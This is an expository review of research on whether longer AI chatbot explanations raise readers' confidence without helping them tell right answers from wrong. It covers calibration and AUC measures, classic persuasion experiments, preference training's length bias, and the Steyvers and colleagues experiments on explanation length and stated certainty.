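# Answer Length and Explanation Detail as Cues to AI Confidence

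## How readers judge an AI answer, and how that judgement is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, usually explain their answers, in anything from a line to a page. Psychologists and computer scientists have begun to study whether the length of an explanation, regardless of its content, changes how likely people think the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Later experiments have only partly supported these findings.

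Suppose a tenant who knows no property law asks a chatbot whether a lease is binding when only one of the flat's two owners has signed it. The chatbot says yes and adds one line about one owner's power to act for both. If it had instead followed the same yes with three paragraphs on joint ownership, agency and the exceptions, the tenant might well have felt surer of the answer, even though it would be no more likely to be right.

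A tenant reading an AI's answer about property law can't check it against what they already know, as a property lawyer could. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments were in much the same position. They saw the model's answer before giving their own, and in 82% of responses they gave the same answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

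A chatbot could help such a reader by displaying its model confidence, the probability that the model assigns to its answer, but chat products normally leave that number out. It could also link to a source. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, from conversations held up to 2025. Of these answers, 1.33% contained a written web address, while 31.9% invoked research, reports, experts or another outside authority.

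People can check an AI answer outside the chat, and many say they do. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered the question on checking said they check at least some of the time. But nobody checks everything, so readers have to choose which answers to check, often based on their impression of the answer and the chatbot. *The Decision to Verify*, a 2026 experiment, partly supports this. It found that people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to compare its answer with other sources, although personal habit mattered most.

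Readers have some reason to treat fluency as a sign of accuracy. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that in everyday talk it tends to go with familiarity, honesty and competence. Articulate prose also used to require education and editing. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) argues that generative AI breaks this link, because a model can produce polished text with almost no effort whether or not the content is sound. The same is plausibly true of length. A person who can write three paragraphs on joint ownership has probably studied it, but a model can write as much in support of a wrong answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) lists answer length among the superficial features that may sway non-experts. Whether length is in fact uninformative is an empirical question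 about the models. If correct answers came with fuller explanations, readers who relied on length would do better than chance.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Confidence here means human confidence, a reader's estimate of the probability that a particular answer is correct. Experimenters have to define the term because users disagree on what it means. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people about confidence percentages on a chatbot's answers. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between interpretations within a single interview.

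Trust is a broader concept. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, which discusses autopilots and industrial controllers and predates today's chatbots, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves that person vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, here accepting an answer or acting on it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but lack the time to switch it on. People can even rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human teaching staff more than AI but relied more on the AI, apparently because it was socially easier to ask.

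A result for one of these measures therefore may not apply to the others. A three-paragraph answer might raise the tenant's confidence in that answer without changing their general opinion of the chatbot or their decision about whether to sign. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of the task affected how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

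People can rely on an AI too much, by accepting or acting on a wrong answer (overreliance), or too little, by rejecting a right one (underreliance). Lee and See give an example of each from older technology. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers that would have helped them.

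### Calibration and discrimination

A set of confidence ratings can score well on calibration and poorly on discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. For example, a well-calibrated reader who says 75% is right about three times in four. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of their average level.

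The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the ratings into bins (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), compare average confidence with actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m)-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the total number of ratings, *M* the number of bins, |*B<sub>m</sub>*| the number of ratings in bin *m*, and conf and acc the average confidence and the share of correct answers in that bin. Suppose readers are about 90% confident in 60 answers, 45 of which are right, and about 60% confident in another 40, 24 of which are right. Their confidence is 15 points too high in the first bin and exact in the second, so ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0, or 9 points. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. Since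 ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, it helps to report average confidence minus accuracy as well; a positive figure means overconfidence.

For discrimination the common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{\text{number of pairs }(r,w)\text{ with }p_r>p_w}{R\times W}$$

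Here *R* and *W* are the numbers of right and wrong answers, and *p<sub>r</sub>* and *p<sub>w</sub>* are the reader's confidence ratings for one answer of each kind. The top line counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher rating, so the formula gives the share of all right-wrong pairs that the reader ranked correctly. Many researchers count a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and rating every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

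An example with four answers shows how the two measures can differ. The reader rates each answer with a short explanation and then, in an imagined repeat, with a long one, which raises every rating by 15 points.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, short text | Confidence, long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 80 | 95 |
| B | yes | 60 | 75 |
| C | no | 70 | 85 |
| D | no | 50 | 65 |
| Average | half are correct | 65 | 80 |

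With the short text, the reader ranks A above both C and D, and B above D but not above C. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 0.75. Average confidence is 65% and accuracy is 50%, so the reader is overconfident by 15 points. With the long text, the order and AUC stay the same, but overconfidence doubles to 30 points. The reader has become more confident without getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If readers respond to length even though it is unrelated to accuracy, experiments should find that longer answers raise confidence and leave AUC unchanged.

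ECE is less reliable with only four answers. If all four share one bin, ECE equals the overconfidence, which is 15 points in the first case and 30 in the second. If each answer has its own bin, ECE is 45 points in both cases, because a bin with one answer can only be 0% or 100% accurate. ECE needs many ratings per bin, and its value depends on where the researcher draws the bin boundaries. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) makes this criticism and adds that AUC also shifts with accuracy on the underlying task. The cleanest comparison keeps the questions and answers fixed and varies only the explanation. Even then, if long explanations push many ratings up to 100%, those ratings tie, and AUC may fall although readers' judgement is no worse.

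Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration, or the reverse. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical participant who gives 100% to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. This participant has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration. A reader who says 50% every time, when half the answers are right, has perfect calibration but does not discriminate at all (AUC = 0.5). Poor discrimination is harder to correct than poor calibration, because anyone who knew that long text added 15 points could subtract them, but no such subtraction would put C below B.

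### Accepting more answers of both kinds

Many experiments skip the probability and record only whether participants go along with the AI. The same distinction applies to these choices. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of correct answers that people accept. The false-acceptance rate, *F* (Berger and colleagues use the standard term, false alarm rate), is the share of incorrect answers that they accept. From these come two numbers:

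$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H)+z(F)\,]$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. *d′* measures discrimination, and higher is better. *c* measures people's general tendency to accept answers (below zero) or reject them (above zero), whatever their quality.

Suppose readers accept 70% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones when the explanations are short, and 85% and 69% when they are long. Discrimination (*d′*) stays at about 0.5, while the criterion (*c*) drops from −0.26 to −0.77. This is an acceptance shift, in which readers accept more answers of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

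Whether the shift does harm depends on how accurate the AI is. If 80 out of 100 answers were right, these readers would accept 12 more right answers and about 4 more wrong ones. If only 20 were right, they would accept 3 more right answers and about 15 more wrong ones. People also do not always start out too trusting. Across ten datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people who initially disagreed with the AI took its advice in only 34% of cases where it was right and about 20% where it was wrong. In one of those datasets, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. People would have done better there by deferring more, but only because the AI was more accurate than they were.

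Agreement rates alone cannot show whether an AI's explanations helped people. If long explanations raise agreement with an AI from 60% to 75%, the additional answers people accept might all be right or all be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes this point in a review of 22 studies, eight of which reported how often people agreed with the AI. An experiment on explanation length therefore has to report agreement separately for right and wrong answers.

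### Preference training

Readers' tastes may also shape the answers they get, through preference training, which adjusts a model to produce the kinds of answers that human or AI raters prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the classic version in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between alternative answers to the same question and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that these scores should agree with people's choices. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The reward model is used in place of the raters because they could never read so many answers, but it can learn their biases as well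 as their good judgement, including length bias, a tendency to rate a longer text higher than its content warrants. Developers still use preference training, now alongside other stages such as training on tasks with checkable results. For example, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning.

### What each kind of evidence can show

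Only experiments on readers directly test whether length changes belief. The experimenter randomly chooses who sees the long version, so any difference in confidence must come from the text or from chance. These experiments are worse at showing what people do when the answer has real consequences. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novices as participants and seven used a simulated AI.

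Researchers can study model output without readers by counting the words in each answer, marking it right or wrong, and checking whether length is related to correctness. This shows whether length is a useful cue to correctness, but not how much people rely on it.

Conversation logs show how real users respond to answers to their own questions. Biswas and Lin classified each user's next message as accepting, checking or challenging the answer, but "accepting" means only that the user carried on without a visible check. The logs don't record clicks on sources, searches elsewhere or private doubts. The answers also were not randomly assigned, so a hard question may lead to a longer answer and also make the user more wary.

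Preference data record which of two answers a rater chose. A preference for longer answers is easy to find but hard to interpret, because the longer answer may also be better, and liking an answer is different from believing it. Researchers can also run training experiments in which they change only the reward, then measure whether answers become longer and whether they become more accurate. Finding out how readers judge the longer answers still requires an experiment with people.

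## Psychology experiments on argument quantity and empty reasons

Decades before chatbots existed, psychologists gave people texts with more or fewer arguments, or more or fewer words, and measured how far readers changed their minds. Research on AI explanations often borrows from this work. For example, in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) infer from psychological research that an explanation can change beliefs merely by being present, whatever its quality. The classic experiments support a narrower claim, and some suggest the opposite.

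### Two routes to persuasion

Weighing an argument takes effort, and people don't always make it. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) varied the quality of a message's arguments and the expertise of its source. Readers' attitudes depended mainly on the quality of the arguments when the issue affected them personally, and mainly on the source's expertise when it didn't. Petty and Cacioppo call these the central and peripheral routes to persuasion.

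Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, makes a similar distinction. Systematic readers try to understand the arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. Heuristic readers apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right, and may accept the conclusion without taking in the arguments. The rule saves effort but is less reliable, since it leads people to accept some conclusions they would have rejected on a closer reading and to reject others they would have accepted. Chaiken therefore expected people to read carefully when they had a reason to get the answer right.

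People don't always use the number of arguments as a shortcut for judging a message. In Chaiken's first experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for switching to a trimester system. Earlier in the interview, the administrator had either praised or insulted undergraduates. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss something else were swayed by likability but not by the number of arguments. The first group read more carefully, and the extra arguments presumably persuaded them by giving them more reasons.

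### Three arguments or nine

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, found a different result for readers with little at stake. Students read a message in favor of compulsory comprehensive exams at their university. It gave either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students learned that the exams would start the next year, others in ten years. Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, quote one argument of each quality. The strong one was that the national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it introduced the exams. The weak one was that examining graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination.

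Students for whom the exams were ten years away found nine arguments more persuasive than three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. They also found nine weak arguments more persuasive than three strong ones. Students who faced the exams the next year found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three strong ones, but nine weak arguments less persuasive than three weak ones. Another experiment in the same paper compared three strong arguments, three weak ones and all six together. Students with little at stake agreed most when given all six. Those with much at stake agreed no more when given all six than when given only the three strong ones.

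Nine arguments differ from three in content as well as length. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, came closer to varying length alone. First, 120 psychology students spent a few minutes listing what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it, which gave a rough measure of how much knowledge each could draw on. A week or two later, they read an interview in which a biology graduate student gave three arguments against environmental protection. The strong arguments cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and the weak ones cited sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company. The long versions averaged about 160 words and the short ones 71 to 83. The extra words added detail but essentially no new information, and students in a pretest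 rated the long and short versions as similarly strong.

The table shows the students' opinions after reading, on a 15-point scale where higher numbers are closer to the speaker's view. Their average before reading was 2.18.

| Knowledge of the topic | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 |
| Moderate | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 |
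| Much | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 |

Among students who knew little, the long versions moved opinions 1.3 to 1.7 points further than the short ones, and the quality of the arguments made no significant difference. Students who knew a lot responded to quality, and length moved their opinions by less than 0.2 points, but they still rated the speaker as more expert after the long version. Readers can apparently see a wordy source as more expert without believing its conclusion any more.

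Of the early experiments, this one is closest to reading an AI answer, but it was small, with 8 to 14 students in each cell of the table. Length had a significant effect only in the low-knowledge group, and the difference in effect between the three groups was not statistically significant. The experiment measured opinions on a policy, whereas readers of AI answers often want to know whether a factual claim is true.

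The number of arguments has not always mattered. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a 1987 study, gave some students a stake in the issue by letting them vote on the questions in their own final exam. It compared nine arguments with three and found no significant overall effect. The arguments turned out to be of moderate quality, so the extra ones may have done little to sway careful readers in either direction.

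### When saying more backfires

Adding reasons can make a case less persuasive even when all of them are true and relevant. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either ten reasons to quit from a US National Institutes of Health campaign or only the two strongest. On a seven-point scale, the smokers' inclination to quit averaged 3.90 after the full list and 5.36 after the short one. Weaver and colleagues suggest that readers average the strength of the reasons instead of adding it up, so a weak reason, such as better-smelling clothes, reduces the effect of a strong one, such as the risk of a heart attack. People choosing the reasons don't seem to expect this. When another 34 people imagined running the campaign, 88% recommended the list of ten.

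Another experiment, on reasons to exercise, fits the two-route account. Students who enjoyed thinking hard expressed stronger intentions to exercise after the three best reasons (4.99 out of 7) than after ten (3.66). Those who didn't enjoy it expressed slightly stronger intentions after ten reasons (4.62) than after three (4.21), but the difference was not significant.

Readers may also suspect the motives of someone who argues at length. In *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023), Catapano describes experiments with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala. In one, people saw a social media post that gave either three or nine arguments for a brand of cold-brew coffee. Nine arguments made the writer seem more expert but also more biased. People who saw nine rated the coffee slightly higher but were no more interested in trying it. In another experiment, ten positive reviews of a restaurant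 by the same person persuaded readers no more than one review did. Catapano thinks the impressions of expertise and bias largely cancel out. They might not when a chatbot answers a question about a lease, since the chatbot has no obvious product to sell.

Complicated wording can also count against a writer. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, replaced ordinary words in graduate-school application essays with longer synonyms, which made the essays harder to read. Readers thought less of the applicants. In related experiments, needlessly complex wording made authors seem less intelligent. These results are evidence against the idea that anything elaborate impresses non-experts, but they don't directly contradict Wood and colleagues, who added words without making the text noticeably harder to follow. A chatbot's three paragraphs are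 usually easy to read, so they won't necessarily make readers think less of it.

### The photocopier experiment

The best-known evidence that people respond to the mere form of an explanation comes from short spoken requests. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had experimenters approach 120 people who were about to use a university photocopier in New York and ask to go first, with 5 or 20 pages to copy. Some experimenters gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a photocopier could say. Langer and colleagues call this last kind of reason placebic, after the placebo pill. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person and large if the experimenter had more.

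| Favour | No reason | "Because I have to make copies" | "Because I'm in a rush" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 people | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one when the favour was small. When the favour was large, the empty reason had no effect, while the real one seemed to help. Langer and colleagues conclude that people often follow a familiar script, in which they agree to a request if it comes with a reason, and consider the reason itself only when agreeing would inconvenience them.

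These numbers are weak evidence for such a large claim. For the small favour, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason and 14 of 15 agreed when given the empty one, a difference of five people. For large favours, the real reason's advantage over the other two fell just short of statistical significance. One of the two experimenters also knew what the study was meant to show.

Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated Langer and colleagues' experiment with reasons that sounded equally complete but differed in how good they were. In the first of four studies, with 82 people at copying machines, fewer complied when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was "because I feel really sick". If people were only listening for any reason at all, both should have worked equally well. Two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, compared similarly poor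 reasons with the original requests. The poor reasons did worse again, and neither study replicated the earlier result. In the fourth study, Folkes told 69 undergraduates to think carefully about the requests, and concluded from their pattern of responses that people do process what a reason says.

The original finding has continued to spread despite this challenge. The blog post *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) found that other works had cited the photocopier paper 1,514 times, often without scepticism. AI researchers use the idea as well. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) gave software users explanations with no new information, and the users rated them as just as satisfying as useful ones. But letting someone use a photocopier is different from believing them, since a person can think "because I have to make copies" is a silly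 reason and still say yes to avoid being rude.

### Is length a shortcut or fair evidence?

If the two-route account applies to AI answers, length should most influence readers who cannot or will not evaluate the content. The experiments by Chaiken and by Petty and Cacioppo mostly concern readers who won't, because they have little at stake. The tenant asking about a lease has a lot at stake and will probably read every word, but still can't tell a sound point about joint ownership from an unsound one. The evidence for readers like the tenant comes mainly from Wood and colleagues. A property lawyer should respond to the quality of the points instead, and might trust the answer less if the extra paragraphs were weak.

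Relying on length need not be irrational, however. Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn the rule from experience, because strong cases have tended to come with longer and more detailed arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) go further and argue that there is only one route to persuasion, on which a cue such as the source's expertise is evidence in the same way as an argument is. Length can be treated in this way too, using Bayes' rule:

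$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{long})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{long})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{long}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{long}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Suppose a source is right 70% of the time and gives a long explanation with 60% of its right answers but 40% of its wrong ones. A reader who sees a long explanation should raise their confidence in the answer from 70% to about 78%. If long explanations were equally common with right and wrong answers, the reader's confidence should stay at 70%.

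Bower and colleagues (2024), in *How Experts and Novices Judge Other People's Knowledgeability from Language Use*, offer some support for the idea that people who know more make more specific statements, and that listeners can use this to judge knowledge. One group of participants answered general knowledge questions and described pictures from areas such as basketball and cartoons. A second group read the descriptions and judged which of two people knew more. They chose correctly about 65% of the time from a single description, where guessing would give 50%. Judges who knew little about the area relied on the number of specific statements, true or not. More knowledgeable judges marked people down for specific statements that were false.

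A novice's rule of trusting longer, more detailed answers can work fairly well with people and still fail with a chatbot that produces false details as readily as true ones. An experiment in which longer answers raise confidence can't show on its own whether readers are being careless or drawing a reasonable inference from how people usually talk. Feedback could help separate these explanations. If readers saw over many questions that the model's long answers were wrong as often as its short ones, a reasonable reader would stop trusting the long ones more, while someone following a habit would continue.

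## The experiment that varied explanation length and stated certainty

Wood and colleagues found that extra words swayed readers who knew little about a policy, but an opinion about a policy can't be marked right or wrong. Questions with known answers allow a stricter test. In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had people judge AI answers whose explanations varied in length and stated certainty. They published an expanded version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. It added a third AI model, a third explanation length and more participants, and it provides stronger evidence that length matters.

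### The questions and the models' confidence

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of 14,042 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered all of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 5,000 short-answer questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection.

Steyvers and colleagues also needed the models' own confidence in their answers. For multiple choice, the prompt gave the question and its options and stopped just where the model had to supply a letter. At that point a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers took the five most likely tokens, kept the letters A to D, and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one:

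$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j\in\{A,B,C,D\}}e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to letter *k*. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.15, C 0.03 and D 0.02, with the rest going to other tokens. The probabilities of the four letters add up to 0.80, so model confidence in A is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75.

Trivia questions are open-ended, so they have no answer letters to compare. For such questions, Steyvers and Peters describe a method in which the model first writes an answer, and a second prompt then asks it whether that answer is true or false. The probability the model gives to "true" is used as its confidence.

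The researchers chose questions to cover the range of model confidence roughly evenly, rather than at random. They used 350 multiple-choice questions each for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with 35 from each of ten topics, and 336 trivia questions for GPT-4o. This gave them many low-confidence answers, but it also lowered the accuracy of two models. GPT-3.5 was right on 63% of all the MMLU questions but 55% of its 350, and GPT-4o dropped from 85% to 63%. PaLM 2 barely changed, from 51% to 50%. Participants who expected either GPT model to perform as usual would have been overconfident for that reason alone. Comparisons between long and short explanations don't have this problem, because both came with the same questions.

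### Nine styles of explanation

The main experiments had 301 participants, who judged 40 questions each. For each question, participants read the model's answer and explanation, estimated the probability that the answer was right, and then chose or wrote their own answer. One group of 122 participants saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. The other 179 saw explanations in nine styles, which combined three levels of certainty (not sure, somewhat sure and sure) with three lengths.

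Steyvers and colleagues produced the long versions by telling the model which answer it had given and asking it to explain why it was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of it. For the short versions, they asked for a very short explanation in as few words as possible. The third version stated only the level of certainty, without reasons. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short version and 9 for the statement of certainty. The long and short versions had medians of 64 and 24 words for PaLM 2, and 95 and 24 for GPT-4o.

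One physics question asks what two carts have in common just after one runs into the other and sticks to it. GPT-3.5 correctly chose A, velocity. The table summarises its explanations at the lowest and highest levels of certainty.

| Stated certainty | Long | Short | Certainty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sure | The carts might be moving in different directions, but A is still most likely, because they stick together | The carts may have different velocities before and after the collision; the correct answer is D (linear momentum) | "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." |
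| Sure | The carts stick together and momentum is conserved, so they share a velocity; because their masses differ, their kinetic energies and momenta do not match | Velocity is conserved in collisions, so the carts end up with the same one | "I am sure that the answer is [A]." |

Each participant saw a question only once, in one of nine styles. The researchers rotated the styles so that, across participants, each question appeared about equally often in each style. This kept harder questions from being concentrated among the long explanations, as they might be in conversation logs.

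### Default explanations

With the models' ordinary explanations, participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Model confidence separated them much better.

| Model | AUC, model confidence | AUC, readers | ECE, model confidence | ECE, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 10 points | 26 points |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15 points | 29 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 14 points | 17 points |

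Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. In the first version of the study, their confidence averaged 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for PaLM 2, although the models were right on only 55% and 50% of the questions. Readers of GPT-4o's answers had a smaller calibration error but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The error was probably smaller because GPT-4o was right more often, so readers' high confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

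A model's doubt may not show in its text, so the gap in AUC does not prove that participants read carelessly. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Preference training may reward convincing explanations, and a model that has already committed to an answer may continue with whatever text fits it best. Their default prompt probably encouraged this, because it stated the model's answer and asked the model to explain it, which gave it little occasion to mention doubts.

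### The effect of length

Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after a bare statement of certainty. Steyvers and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which divide the probability of the data if there is a real difference by their probability if there is none. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations, and over 100 for short explanations versus bare statements. By the usual convention, anything above 10 is strong evidence.

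Long explanations did not help people tell the AI's correct answers from its incorrect ones. AUC was 0.54 when people read a full paragraph of explanation and 0.57 when they read only a statement of certainty, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Those who read only the statement had to judge the answer from the question and what they already knew.

Both figures are below the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations, probably because of the certainty wording. The researchers attached "sure" and "not sure" to right and wrong answers alike, so the wording raised or lowered ratings regardless of correctness.

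The first version of the study found much less evidence that length matters. For GPT-3.5, confidence did not clearly differ between long and short explanations at any of the three levels of certainty (each Bayes factor was below 1). For PaLM 2, longer explanations raised confidence when the model said it was not sure (Bayes factor over 100), but the paper reports no such effect for the other two wordings. That version had 40 participants per model in this experiment, compared with about 60 in the published one, and it didn't include GPT-4o or the bare statements. The smaller sample could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the published evidence that adding a short explanation raises confidence is stronger than the evidence that lengthening it raises confidence further.

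### What a Bayes factor of 0.23 means

The Bayes factor for the difference in AUC, 0.54 against 0.57, was 0.23. The data were therefore about 4.3 times as likely (1 / 0.23) if length made no difference to discrimination as if it did. Steyvers and colleagues count values between 1/10 and 1/3 as moderate evidence for no difference. Someone who began with the two possibilities at even odds should now put the probability of no difference at

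$$\frac{1}{1+0.23}\approx 0.81$$

That leaves a 19% chance of some difference, though different starting odds would give a different figure. The result also depends on how large a difference the researchers considered plausible. They used standard settings, which allow for fairly large effects. If the true effect is tiny, these settings tend to favour "no difference", because the data fit an effect of zero better than a large one.

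The AUC estimates are noisy too. With 40 questions spread over three lengths, each participant judged about 13 at each length, perhaps 7 right and 6 wrong. Someone guessing on 13 such questions would typically get an AUC about 0.17 above or below 0.5. Even in averages over 179 people, chance would ordinarily produce differences of about 0.02 between two lengths, so the observed drop of 0.03 could be luck or a small real harm. Since the average fell, long explanations are unlikely to have helped readers substantially.

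### Length compared with certainty wording

Stated certainty affected average confidence more than length did. In the first version, average confidence fell from 77% with GPT-3.5's default explanations to 52% with its "not sure" explanations, and from 75% to 48% for PaLM 2. The published paper plots average confidence for all nine styles without printing the numbers, and the plot also shows a larger difference between "not sure" and "sure" than between short and long.

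A reader who is told how sure the model is may therefore need length less as a clue. Default explanations rarely mention certainty, so length might matter more in ordinary use. The experiment didn't test this, because the researchers varied length only in explanations that stated a level of certainty.

Participants agreed only moderately about which styles deserved more confidence. The researchers averaged each person's ratings for each of the nine styles and correlated the averages between pairs of people. The mean correlation was 0.55 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.34 for GPT-4o, so some people probably responded quite differently from the average.

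The evidence that certainty wording changed people's confidence is also stronger than the evidence that the number of words did. In a further experiment with 81 people, the models rewrote their default explanations to sound not sure, somewhat sure or sure. For the question about the carts, the three versions contain almost the same physics, sentence by sentence, with different hedges. Participants were still more confident when the explanations sounded surer. Steyvers and colleagues ran no matching experiment that changed only the number of words and kept the reasoning the same.

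### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Since people respond to stated certainty, a chatbot might help them by sounding sure only when its model confidence is high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by simulation. They set two thresholds on model confidence (0.65 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5) to decide which answers should come with "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" explanations, and kept only the ratings from trials where the participant had happened to see the matching wording. In those trials AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and 0.65 for PaLM 2, up from about 0.6 with default explanations, and calibration error fell for all three models. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same ratings, which somewhat inflates the result, but GPT-3.5's AUC still averaged 0.65 across all the thresholds they tried. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate,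 because people who rightly doubted the model seldom knew a better answer. The experiments trained no models, and no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence, although UC Irvine (2025) reported in its announcement of the study that AI tools can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty.

### Was it the words or the content?

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations shallowly and relied on simple cues such as length. Their results fit this account, but the long and short explanations also differed in content, because the model wrote each from a separate prompt.

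The explanations about the carts show how much this can matter. The long "sure" explanation gives a reason to reject the other options, while the short one contains a mistake, since collisions conserve momentum, not velocity. A reader who remembers school physics would be right to find the long one more convincing. The short "not sure" explanation ends by naming a different answer, D, so a reader who then lowers their confidence in A is responding reasonably to what the text says.

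Stated certainty wasn't constant across lengths either. The long "not sure" explanation begins with doubt but ends by calling A the most likely answer, so it sounds surer overall than the short one. This might explain why the one clear effect of length in the first version, found with PaLM 2, appeared only in the "not sure" explanations. When a model has to explain uncertainty in as few words as possible, it may leave out everything that supports its answer.

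The AUC result counts against part of this objection. If the extra content in long explanations had been better for right answers than for wrong ones, participants who took it in should have been better at telling the two apart, and they were not. But extra content can be persuasive without being informative. A reader who carefully weighs three plausible reasons for a wrong answer will become more confident in it.

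GPT-3.5's explanations of its wrong answers sometimes contained clues to the error that readers could spot without expertise. In one chemistry question, the task is to find the misnamed compound among four. The correct answer is C, "aluminum tribromide", which should be aluminum bromide, but GPT-3.5 chose B, iron(III) nitrate. Its long "sure" explanation gives the correct name of that compound as iron(III) nitrate, exactly as printed in option B. Readers could have caught the contradiction by comparing the explanation with the question. The short "somewhat sure" explanation contains the same contradiction, so the extra words in the long one did not make it easier to find.

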